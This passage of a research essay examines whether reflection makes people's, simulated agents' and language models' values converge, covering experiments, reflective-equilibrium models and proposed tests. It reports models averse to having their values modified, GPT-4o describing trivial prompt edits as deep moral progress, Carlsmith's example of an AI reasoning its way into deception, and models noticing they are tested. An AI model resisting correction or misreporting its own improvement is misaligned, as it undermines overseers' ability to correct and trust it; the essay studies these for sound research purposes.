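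These experiments were likely to detect moderate effects but not small ones, and their cases were about knowledge, belief and names, not values. Each participant also answered only once, in one condition, so the percentages can't show how many individuals changed their answers. They would stay the same if as many people switched from yes to no as from no to yes.

Expertise doesn't seem to help much either. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published a study of professional philosophers' judgements about moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by letting it kill one. The order of the cases affected philosophers' answers at least as much as it affected other academics' answers. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers made participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of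 the case.

People can also give reasons for views they don't hold. In a 2012 experiment on choice blindness, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. So a tester shouldn't assume that someone who can defend a view has thought it through.

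America in One Room, held in 2019, involved something closer to the kind of reflection that might change political or moral views. It was a deliberative poll, in which ordinary citizens read briefing material, question experts and discuss policy in small groups. More than 500 American voters spent a long weekend on five major issues. Compared with a control group who didn't attend, Republican and Democratic participants moved considerably closer together on policy. This is the most direct evidence here that reflection can reduce disagreement between people. But participants both received information and talked to each other, so it's unclear which reduced their disagreement.

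### Allowing for noise

None of these studies was meant to measure a contraction ratio, which is the distance between people's values after reflection divided by the distance before. For example, if two people start 10 apart and finish 6 apart, the ratio is 0.6, and reflection seems to have removed 40% of their disagreement.

But people's answers to the same questions vary from one sitting to the next. Suppose that when someone retakes the questionnaire two weeks later, without having reflected, their new answers are typically 5 away from their old ones. Two people with identical values would then also appear to be about 5 apart. The measured ratio could hardly fall below 0.5 however much people's values converged, and 0.6 is close to that minimum.

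If the errors are random and unrelated to people's real values, they add to the distance in the way that the sides of a right-angled triangle determine its longest side:

measured distance² = real distance² + noise².

The real distance was therefore √(100 − 25), or about 8.7, before reflection and √(36 − 25), or about 3.3, afterwards. The corrected ratio is 0.38, so reflection removed about 62% of the disagreement. These figures are averages over many pairs of people, because the formula can be badly wrong for a single pair.

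This assumes that people's answers are as noisy after reflection as before, which may not be true. The table shows how the result changes with the noise after reflection, keeping the measured distances at 10 and 6 and the noise before reflection at 5.

| Noise after reflection | Real distance after reflection | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.38 |
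| 6 | 0 | 0 |

A fall in noise can look like convergence even when nobody's values have changed. Suppose the measured distance falls from 10 before reflection to 6 afterwards, while the noise falls from 8 to zero. The real distance was √(100 − 64) = 6 before reflection and is still 6 afterwards, so the measured ratio is 0.6 but the corrected ratio is 1.

Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model of attitudes to risk to the students' choices. They estimated that the variance of the random errors in those choices fell by 70%, with no systematic change in average risk aversion. This drop would have made the students seem to move closer together even if their underlying attitudes to risk had stayed the same.

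The correction also magnifies small errors. If the noise is 5 throughout and the true average of the measured distances after reflection could be between 5.5 and 6.5, the corrected ratio could be between about 0.26 and 0.48. A tester needs more people the closer the final distance is to the noise.

### A design that would test convergence

A better experiment would measure people's values several times and vary the order in which they meet the arguments. It could work like this:

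1. Participants answer the same questions about their values twice, two weeks apart, without any reflection in between.
2. The tester randomly assigns most of them to read the same set of arguments in different orders, and the rest to spend the same amount of time on unrelated reading.
3. The people with the arguments read them alone, write down their reasons and resolve any contradictions they want to resolve.
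4. Everyone answers the questions again, and then once more two weeks later.
5. Everyone answers them a final time after six months.

The tester can use the repeated measurements to estimate the noise before and after reflection, then calculate the corrected ratio between people separately for pairs who read the arguments in the same order and pairs who read them in different orders. Suppose that, after correcting for noise, both kinds of pair start 8 apart. Same-order pairs finish 4 apart (a ratio of 0.5), and different-order pairs finish 7 apart (a ratio of 0.88). A tester who gave everybody the arguments in the same order would report that reflection halves disagreement, even though much of the agreement came from the shared order.

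The ratio within one person is calculated differently. Some participants repeat the reflection months later, with the arguments in a new order. The tester divides the distance between the results of the two reflections by the distance between the person's first two sets of answers. The tester doesn't subtract the noise from the denominator, because the denominator is the noise. A ratio above 1 would mean that changing the order of the arguments changes the person's results by more than their usual inconsistency.

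The closest available figures come from the Cornell students. Their initial choices differed between the two sessions 31.9% of the time and their final choices 27.8% of the time, a ratio of 0.87. This ratio is a rough guide, because the students had already reflected once before the second session and most saw different sums of money in it. People may also repeat the final choices they remember from the first session, which would make their reflection look more stable than it is.

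There is no special reason to treat any one procedure as correct, so the tester should repeat the experiment with others, such as discussion or much longer reading. Participants would still have far less than full information. But finding that the ratio keeps falling as reflection gets longer would be more informative than any single ratio.

### How the experiment could go wrong

People may change their answers because they think the researchers want them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), a working paper on whether people regard breaking such rules as a mistake, describes the field's two main methods as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Benjamin and colleagues checked for this pressure by also asking students to reconsider pairs of answers that already matched. Students revised only 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the mismatches, so they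 didn't change their answers whenever someone asked about them. But a student who only wanted to look consistent would also have left the matching answers alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better check, because people who want to look consistent should follow a bad rule as readily as a good one. A test of values could include some deliberately poor arguments. If those change people's answers as much as the good ones do, the changes aren't evidence of insight.

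When a tester selects people who disagree strongly, regression to the mean can make them appear to converge. Some of them will have seemed far apart only because of chance errors, and they will score closer together the next time they answer, whether or not they reflect. Suppose noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in the differences between people's scores, and both the real differences and the errors are normally distributed. Pairs selected for being 20 points apart on the first questionnaire should then be about 15 apart on the second, a ratio of 0.75 without any reflection. The people given the unrelated reading would show the same drop. To avoid it, the tester can use the first questionnaire to select pairs and the second to measure their starting distance.

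People who reflect in groups may just conform to their group. If so, members of each group will move closer together, but the groups won't. For example, the distance between members of the same group might fall from 10 to 4 while the distance between members of different groups stays at 10. Deliberative polls allow this comparison because they put people into many small groups. The tester should assign people to groups at random and collect their answers privately.

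The questions may also be too easy. If nearly everyone agrees from the start that stealing from the poor is wrong, reflection has little disagreement to remove, and the ratio depends almost entirely on noise. Everyday questions are likely to have this problem, while questions about endless repeated bliss or life in an experience machine would be more informative. The tester should test the questions beforehand and drop any on which the distance between people is no larger than the noise.

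Finally, people may drift back to their old views. In the Cornell experiment, the average number of sets of circular preferences per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, but had risen to 0.8 by the start of the second, a few weeks later. Many of those students considered different sums of money the second time, so they weren't simply returning to their old answers, but they had lost most of the consistency they had gained. The six-month follow-up would show whether the same thing happens to people's values, and the tester should report the ratio from the follow-up alongside the earlier one.

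## Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have built computer models of reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's judgements and principles fit together. A tester can restart a model from the same views as often as they like, and so compare different orders of reflection. Nobody can take the same human participant through every possible order, because a person can meet an argument for the first time only once.

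### A score for fitting together

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences, their negations and the valid arguments that link them. An agent accepts some sentences, rejects others and has no view on the rest. These are the agent's commitments, and they may contradict each other indirectly. The agent also has a theory, a consistent set of sentences from the same list that serve as principles. The model scores the combination:

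score = *α*ₐ × account + *α*ₛ × systematicity + *α*_f × faithfulness.

The three weights add up to 1. Each of the three measures is 1 − *x*², where *x* stands for a kind of failure:

- For account, *x* is the mismatch between the commitments and what the theory implies, divided by the number of sentences. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the mismatch. An implication on which the agent has no view adds 0.3.
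- For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies (including the principles themselves).
- For faithfulness, *x* is the number of starting commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences. New commitments cost nothing.

The agent first keeps the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then keeps the theory fixed and picks the best commitments. It breaks ties at random. The process stops when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that it always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many states.

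### One cycle with four sentences

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to save five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five workers.
4. You must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.

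Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. The agent starts by accepting the first three and has no view on the fourth. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Here are some of the theories the agent could choose in the first step:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 4 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
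| Sentences 1 and 2 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.669 | 1 | 0.818 |

Sentence 4 scores highest, although it contradicts one of the agent's judgements. The agent then reconsiders its commitments. Accepting sentence 4 while keeping sentence 2 would raise the score to 0.966, but accepting it and rejecting sentence 2 raises the score to 0.994, the highest available. Another round changes nothing, so the agent ends up believing that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

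Many people would rather keep that judgement and give up the principle. The agent does this too if the weights are 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25, another combination that Freivogel tested. The theory consisting of sentences 1, 2 and 3 then scores slightly higher than sentence 4, 0.947 to 0.942. The agent goes on to reject sentence 4 and ends with a score of 0.950. The other endpoint would score 0.984 under these weights, but the agent could reach it only by changing its theory and commitments at the same time. So the same judgements and arguments can lead to two endpoints that differ on half of the sentences, depending on the weights.

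### One agent, several endpoints

An agent can also reach different endpoints with the same weights. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, which has seven sentences, an agent starts with five commitments. Two rival principles would each explain three of these commitments and contradict a fourth. The principles are equally good, so the agent picks one at random. The two possible endpoints contradict each other on four of the seven sentences.

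To see how common this is, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and ran the model from two random starting points for each set, following every branch when options tied. He counted an endpoint only if it had the highest possible score and the agent's commitments there were exactly what the theory implies. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such endpoint, and 77% of those led to only one. In the other 23%, an agent with fixed starting values, arguments and weights could reach more than one such endpoint. The contraction ratio isn't defined for these cases, since the starting distance is zero.

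Different agents agreed less often. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each agent had a single endpoint, 27% reached the same one.

Freivogel also measured how far apart the agents in each pair were before and after reflection. In his measure, a sentence counts as a full disagreement if the agents contradict each other about it, and as half a disagreement if only one of them has a view on it. The average distances give a rough contraction ratio, with no need to correct for the noise in people's answers.

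| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Same endpoint | Distance before | Distance after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Reflection removes at most about a fifth of the disagreement. In the last two rows it removes almost none, and rounding alone could account for the difference from 1. Freivogel suggests that the demand for a systematic theory brings agents together, because only a few theories explain a lot with a few principles. The table is consistent with this, although the weight on faithfulness changes too.

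These ratios are averages over pairs of agents that mostly started far apart, while value fragility is about agents who start close together. The ratios also leave out the agents who never reached an endpoint of the required kind, nearly half of the total with the main weights.

Freivogel found a larger change when he asked whether two agents could combine their commitments without contradiction. Before reflection, 7% of pairs could, and afterwards 31% could. But an agent who starts with contradictory commitments is incompatible with everybody, so some of this increase comes from agents resolving their own contradictions. Among pairs that were compatible at first, 17% became incompatible.

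### Does anything go?

Critics of reflective equilibrium complain that it could justify almost any view, given a suitable starting point. Freivogel tested this with 30 sets of arguments, running the model from all 2,186 possible starting points in each. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to an endpoint that met his conditions, but they led to only 22 different endpoints. The number of different endpoints rose to 55 with the heaviest weight on faithfulness and fell to 16 with the heaviest weight on systematicity.

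Few combinations of views survive reflection. But in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another, so no moral claim in these simulations was accepted from every starting point. Freivogel replies that people who reach such different results should take their disagreement as a reason to keep reflecting. The agents in the model can't do that, because they never learn what the others concluded.

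### How much depends on the modeller

Freivogel chose his main weights by searching for a combination that often led to the kind of endpoints he wanted to study. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later tested 36 combinations of weights on lists of six to nine sentences. They compared four versions of the model, covering 576,000 set-ups and more than four million branches in total. They found that the results depend crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and they couldn't draw general conclusions about how well any version performs.

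In 58% of the set-ups, more than one state tied for the highest score. In the original version of the model, with the weight on account at its lowest, Freivogel and Cacean found an average of two top-scoring states when systematicity had little weight and 27 when it had a lot. This complicates Freivogel's suggestion that systematicity helps agents converge. More weight on systematicity may reduce the number of endpoints across different starting points while increasing the number of equally good options for each agent.

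A flaw in the measure probably contributes to this. Any theory with a single principle gets a perfect score for systematicity, whether it implies one sentence or ten. If faithfulness had no weight, any consistent principle would get the highest possible overall score as long as the agent accepted exactly what it implied. The agent's starting values would then not affect which endpoints count as best.

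Even the square in 1 − *x*² affects the results, and Freivogel and Cacean point out that the original paper gives no reason for it. They also tried 1 − *x*. In that version, if faithfulness has more weight than account, the best states always keep every starting commitment. If account has more weight, the commitments in the best states always match the theory perfectly. A small change in the weights near the point where they are equal can therefore decide whether reflection can overturn any of the agent's starting commitments.

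### Meeting cases one at a time

Beisbart and colleagues' agents can survey every sentence at once, so random tie-breaks are the only source of path dependence once the weights are fixed. But real people come across new cases over time. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a model in which the order of cases can matter.

A case in the model is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features, such as YYYN. A rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an agent's intuition about a new case conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the limit or change the central case.

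Suppose two agents share a rule that covers the case YYYN and any case that differs from it in one feature. Both then meet NYYY and feel that the rule should cover it. One agent moves the rule's centre to NYYN, and the other moves it to YYYY. Both new rules cover NYYY, but each covers five cases and they share only two.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents. When the agents started with different rules, they usually ended up with nearly ten different ones. Agents who started with the same rule agreed more but still tended to diverge, especially when they had intuitions about many cases, because every conflict gave them another choice to make. The groups came close to full agreement only when their members also shared almost everything else, including the order of the cases and how they resolved conflicts.

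Their model may exaggerate how much agents diverge. Agents never reconsider a case once they have classified it, so an early choice limits all later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this assumption to ensure that each agent reaches an equilibrium, but it also prevents agents from undoing the choices that separated them. They also counted the different rules agents reached without measuring how much those rules differed, so ten endpoints could be ten minor variations on one view.

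### What the simulations leave out

In both models, the researcher decides in advance which sentences or cases the agents can consider. The agents never have new experiences or invent concepts, although people's values often change this way. Beisbart and colleagues' model can't represent the egoist novel from Carlsmith's thought experiment, because the novel persuades its readers without a valid argument. Most of the sentences in the large simulations are meaningless letters linked by random arguments, so a contraction ratio of 0.8 describes agents solving random logical puzzles. Human moral views may be connected quite differently.

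Realistic topics are also much larger. One reconstruction of a famous article on trolley cases needs 25 sentences, which would give an agent about 850 billion sets of commitments to compare at each step. An agent that changes one sentence at a time would have far fewer to compare, but Freivogel and Cacean found that such agents became less likely to reach the best states as the number of sentences grew. They say their results provide no solid basis for extrapolating to larger topics.

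### Adding an optimiser

These simulations end with sets of accepted sentences, but nothing in them acts on those sentences. A tester could test both halves of the fragility claim in one model by turning each agent's final set into a value function, giving it to an optimiser and having the other agents score the result, as in the cross-scoring test for reward models.

The sentences would then need to be about what makes a future good. For example, one might be "novelty is valuable in itself", another might be "contact with reality is valuable in itself", and others could be general principles that support or rule out such claims. The optimiser would divide a fixed stock of resources among the goods an agent values at the end of reflection.

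Suppose A ends up valuing happiness and novelty, while B values both of these and contact with reality. Spending a share *r* of the resources on a good produces √*r* units of it. If both agents add up the amounts of the goods they value, A's optimiser spends half of the resources on each of A's two goods. The result is worth 1.41 to B, who would have got 1.73 from an equal three-way split, so B loses 18%. But if B multiplies the three amounts together, A's ideal future is worth nothing to B, even though each agent values the same goods as before.

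How agents combine goods could therefore determine the result, and the tester shouldn't choose the method for them. The list could include sentences such as "a future without novelty is worthless, however happy it is", so that the agents reflect on this too.

The tester would start with pairs of agents who disagree about a single sentence. With seven sentences, there are 15,295 such pairs. Freivogel has already run his model from every starting point in these pairs and published the raw data, so someone could calculate how reflection affects slight differences without rerunning it. The optimisation half would need new runs with meaningful sentences.

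For each pair, the tester would record the distance and the loss before and after reflection, then repeat the test with other weights and more powerful optimisers. The losses before reflection make sense only for agents whose starting commitments are consistent, which was true of about 55% of the random starting points in Freivogel and Cacean's runs. The results would show whether the loss falls as the distance shrinks or, as with Yudkowsky's phone number, stays high until the endpoints match exactly. The tester could also compare the endpoints that a single agent reaches through different tie-breaks.

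Further runs could give B a sentence missing from A's list, to represent an idea or experience that A never has. If the sentence is about a good that A would otherwise have come to value, A's optimiser will devote nothing to it, however long A reflects. Comparing these runs with the others would show how much of B's loss comes from A's missing concept and how much from different conclusions about ideas they share.

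## Experiments on language models that reflect on their values

As with the simulated agents, a tester can start many copies of a language model from the same state and give them the same arguments in different orders. A language model can also read ordinary prose, so the tester could give it an egoist novel as well as a list of formal arguments. These tests are only useful if the model has values stable enough to reflect on. If its choices change whenever the tester rewords a question, two copies may seem to disagree after reflection only because they read different wordings.

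### Whether language models have stable values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable values by giving models forced choices. They put together 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

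They then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², chosen to fit the answers. In this scheme, the probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick *x* 84% of the time. When these numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the model's preferences hang together. The predictions improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like Francene's holiday preferences, whereas random choices would produce circles 25% of the time.

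When two outcomes were close, some models always picked option A, or always option B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted utilities predict choices better. This is plausible, but it means the coherence is a property of averages over many answers, and a single answer may reveal little.

The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typos, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the questions, but none of these changes gave the models a different task.

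*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences change with context. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts.

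In a separate experiment, the models answered questions comparing countries, such as which has better vibes. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also varied the wording of the question and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
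| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) |

The temperature result is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold, but the effect of the task is much too large for chance to explain.

Trade-offs between outcomes were less stable than rankings. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues compared such exchange rates across contexts and found that, for the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. For one pair in twenty in Mistral Small 4, the largest was more than 155 times the smallest. Such extreme figures are hard to interpret because utilities are measured from a "no change" outcome set at zero, and dividing by a utility near zero makes the ratio very large. But even when the researchers compared lives with large sums of money, the rate typically varied by a factor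 of 1.89.

One of the unstable preferences concerns changes to an AI's values. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes would reverse, and found that larger models were more averse to reversing strong preferences. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A tester who used only school essays would conclude that this model strongly opposes changes to its values.

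Other studies also give mixed results. *EconEvals* (2025) gave six models 36 versions of a question about patience, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in their scores. But the versions differed only in the names of the people mentioned. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), superficial changes to the format of a survey often shifted models' answers by more than the differences between human cultures. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), rephrasing made little difference to how much Gemini-3.1-Pro would pay for various extras. The amounts varied much more for Llama 3.3 70B, which in some versions would have paid to avoid a view.

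Language models' choices may be more stable than their descriptions of their values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording moderately affected what models reported about their own values but barely affected the decisions they made when guided by a value.

The evidence supports comparing the broad priorities of two models in the same context. Slight differences are harder to measure, because changing the task can affect the results more than the difference the tester wants to detect. The tester should compare the two models in several contexts and report each result separately.

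### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models revise their stated values. Each run began with an empty system prompt (the instructions a model reads before a conversation). The model drafted a new prompt and tested it by talking to copies of itself that used the draft. It could then adopt the draft and leave a message for its successor, or declare that no further change would help.

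Stroganov ran this loop nine times on each of six models, or 54 runs in all. In a third of the runs the model had no goal, in another third its goal was to make itself happier, and in the rest its goal was to make itself better, whatever it took that to mean. Runs normally ended after 20 versions if the model hadn't stopped sooner. Newer models have superseded all six.

Stroganov counts a run as converged if the model decided to stop. This is different from two agents arriving at the same values, and it doesn't show that the revisions achieved anything. To check whether they did, Stroganov took revisions from the runs aimed at self-improvement and had the model answer one of its own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when Stroganov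 swapped their order.

| Model | Runs in which it stopped | New answer better | Old answer better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

(Google had withdrawn Gemini-3 Pro by the time of this check.)

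GPT-4o went through 101 versions of its prompt in one run that Stroganov deliberately extended. It described one revision as a significant improvement in empathy and ethical innovation, but it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". Its answers under the old and new prompts were so similar that the judge changed its choice every time their order was reversed. A tester who read only the model's notes would have seen what looked like prolonged moral development.

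Gemini-3 Pro made large changes but eventually returned to earlier ideas. In one run aimed at happiness, it called itself the Weaver, who ties threads together. In the next version, it objected that a tapestry is dead and called itself the Gardener, who helps things grow. It later criticized the Gardener and moved on to other characters, then eventually returned to the Weaver and the Gardener. It was the Weaver at version 19 and the Gardener at version 20, so its values on reflection would depend on when the tester stopped the run.

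The values clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. They were usually present in the first version, which suggests that the models didn't discover them by reflecting. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without the loop. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own direct answers than to any other model's direct answers.

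The final prompts still varied a lot between runs of the same model. Their average overlap was 0.59 within a model and 0.48 between models, where 1 means that two prompts mention exactly the same values. Two runs of one model therefore differed almost four fifths as much as runs of two different models (0.41 versus 0.52, subtracting each overlap from 1).

These numbers come from keywords in the prompts and may not reflect how the models would behave. Each combination of model and instruction had only three runs. Because every run began with an empty prompt, the experiment has no starting distance and can't provide a contraction ratio.

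### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

A model with stable values would still have to decide how they apply to unfamiliar cases. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that this is a large part of what philosophers do. People learn a concept from a limited range of cases, much as a model learns from its training data. To extend the concept to an unfamiliar case, philosophers look for a reflective equilibrium, and sometimes they revise their existing practice. For example, people deciding whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable might conclude that they were wrong to eat meat.

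Carlsmith calls this kind of philosophy "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to do it, especially in ethics. He thinks different alien species would probably agree on how to judge whether a new technology is safe, since some ways of reasoning lead to better predictions than others, but they might never agree about the pigs. People would still care how an AI extended their concepts, even if their own way of extending them is an accident of human psychology that they couldn't describe. Humans may also differ from each other in how they extend concepts.

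Carlsmith distinguishes being capable of human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it. A superintelligence would probably know how humans would extend their ethics to a new case, but it might not care, so he considers disposition the main problem. This disposition is also hard to train, because nobody can check ethical conclusions against later events the way they can check forecasts.

His example of what can go wrong is an AI that starts out committed to honesty, reflects on it, decides other considerations outweigh it, and begins to deceive people. He worries most about manipulation. A very capable AI would have to work out what counts as manipulation in cases people don't understand, and people would be relying on such AIs for research well before anyone solved the problem.

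But Carlsmith doesn't think an AI has to extend every concept exactly as people do. An AI could have a slightly odd concept of honesty, and a slightly odd way of extending it, which he calls "schmilosophy", and still behave honestly in every case that matters. Many mistakes would also do little harm. If someone who values life can't decide whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, they may not have much reason to care about the answer.

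Carlsmith points out that it's often unclear whether two philosophers started with different concepts or extended the same concept differently. This complicates measuring convergence. Two models might make the same choices in every familiar case, giving a distance of zero, and then diverge because they reason differently. With language models, a tester can try to separate these two sources of disagreement.

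### A branching protocol

The tester first needs two models, A and B, whose values differ slightly in a known way. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, can produce them. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated panel of US citizens, and the model's agreement with the panel on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A tester could train A and B on the same choices but reverse 5% of the answers for B, all on one topic, such as the value of novelty. Fine-tuning also causes random differences, so the tester should train several copies of each.

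Next, A and B answer many forced-choice questions in several contexts. If they actually disagree on 2% of questions, a sample of 1,000 would typically give an estimate between 1.1% and 2.9%, and a sample of 10,000 would narrow that range to between 1.7% and 2.3%. Few people would answer 10,000 questions, but Trhlik and colleagues collected 122,500 choices from each model in their experiment on outcomes.

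The tester then branches each model by starting many copies from the same state and having them reflect. Possible procedures include:

- criticising and rewriting a statement of their values several times;
- debating a disputed case with another copy of the same model;
- talking freely to another copy for a long time;
- seeking a wide reflective equilibrium, which *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes as a model for alignment.

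*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes algorithms for something like the last procedure and links it to greater accuracy and truthfulness. This is a reason to try the procedure, but greater accuracy on factual questions doesn't show that it improves values.

With these four procedures, ten orders of the arguments and five wordings of the instructions, each model needs 200 branches. Running each branch three times would show how much the endpoints vary by chance. As a control, the tester should also have some copies do unrelated work of the same length, such as fixing software. Suppose A and B disagree on 10% of choices at first, on 6% after reflection, and on 7% after fixing software. Reflection then accounts for only one of the four percentage points by which disagreement fell, because unrelated work also reduced it by three. The remaining disagreement includes noise,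 which the tester can estimate by repeating the questions, as with people.

At the end, each copy should write a statement of its values, make new forced choices, and do tasks that involve those values without mentioning them, such as planning a town, where a preference for novelty would affect the design. Asking the copies what they value isn't enough, because *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short and long answers. Some choices should also appear in two framings, as in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which describes a medical treatment as either saving 100 people or letting 200 die.

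A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so a new copy starts without any of the conclusions reached in it. The tester can give the new copy only the original's final statement of values and ask it the same questions. If it makes the choices the original made after reflecting, the statement captures the change. If it makes the choices the original made before reflecting, the change depended on something else in the conversation.

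To find out whether the models differ in their starting values or in how they reason, the tester can have A reflect on B's opening statement of values and B reflect on A's. If the endpoints depend mostly on the statement, the models differ mainly in their starting values. If the endpoints depend mostly on which model did the reflecting, the models differ mainly in how they reason. The swap won't separate the two perfectly, because each model will interpret the other's statement in its own way.

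To test value fragility, the tester has A's endpoints choose the best of many described futures and B's endpoints score the choices, as in the cross-scoring test for reward models. Comparing the losses with those from before reflection would show whether reflection made A and B better judges of each other's interests. The test would still cover only descriptions of futures, and its result would depend on how many A could choose from.

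### Other explanations for the results

Developers train models to present a particular character, so a model that seems to reflect may just be acting out that character. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, explicitly refers to reflective endorsement. If a Claude model says it endorses its values on reflection, its training alone may explain the answer.

A tester can tell some copies of a model that another company made them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used true and false identity cues like this to study how models favour themselves. If the values the copies reach on reflection change with the name they are given, the model is probably following its idea of how that character should reflect. A tester could also fine-tune a model to have two unusual values, one that fits its other values and one that conflicts with them. A model that is reflecting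 should treat the two differently, while one that is only reciting its training might defend both.

**Agreement with the user.** Models may adopt whatever view they think the tester wants. Trhlik and colleagues note that their results don't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. To measure this effect, the tester can hint in half the branches that they hope the model will value novelty more, and in the other half that they hope it will value novelty less, then compare the endpoints of the two halves. Random assignment matters because a tester who chats freely with each copy could give such hints without noticing.

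A model may choose differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In Stroganov's runs, GPT-5.1 used the word "prompt" in 66.5% of its opening messages to the copies it was testing, which made it fairly obvious that something unusual was happening. Gemini-3 Pro did so in only one of 861. A tester can present the same decision in an explicit questionnaire and in a realistic task, then compare the answers before and after reflection. If reflection changes only the questionnaire answers, the model may have learned what to say in tests. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested also helps, although a model could notice the test without mentioning it.

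**Drift in long conversations.** A model's choices may change simply because its context is long. Mazeika and colleagues found very little drift when they revealed software logs to GPT-4o mini in ten stages, but they tracked only seven outcomes, and hours of conversation about happiness might have a bigger effect. The control group of copies that fix software would reveal drift caused by length. A second control group could discuss a topic with similar emotional language but no arguments about values, such as favourite poems. Giving the final statement to a fresh copy also helps, because that copy doesn't have to read the conversation.

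A and B might reach the same values because models trained on similar text tend to develop the same habits. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. A tester who used only models trained on similar text could mistake this tendency for evidence that reflection makes different agents' values converge.

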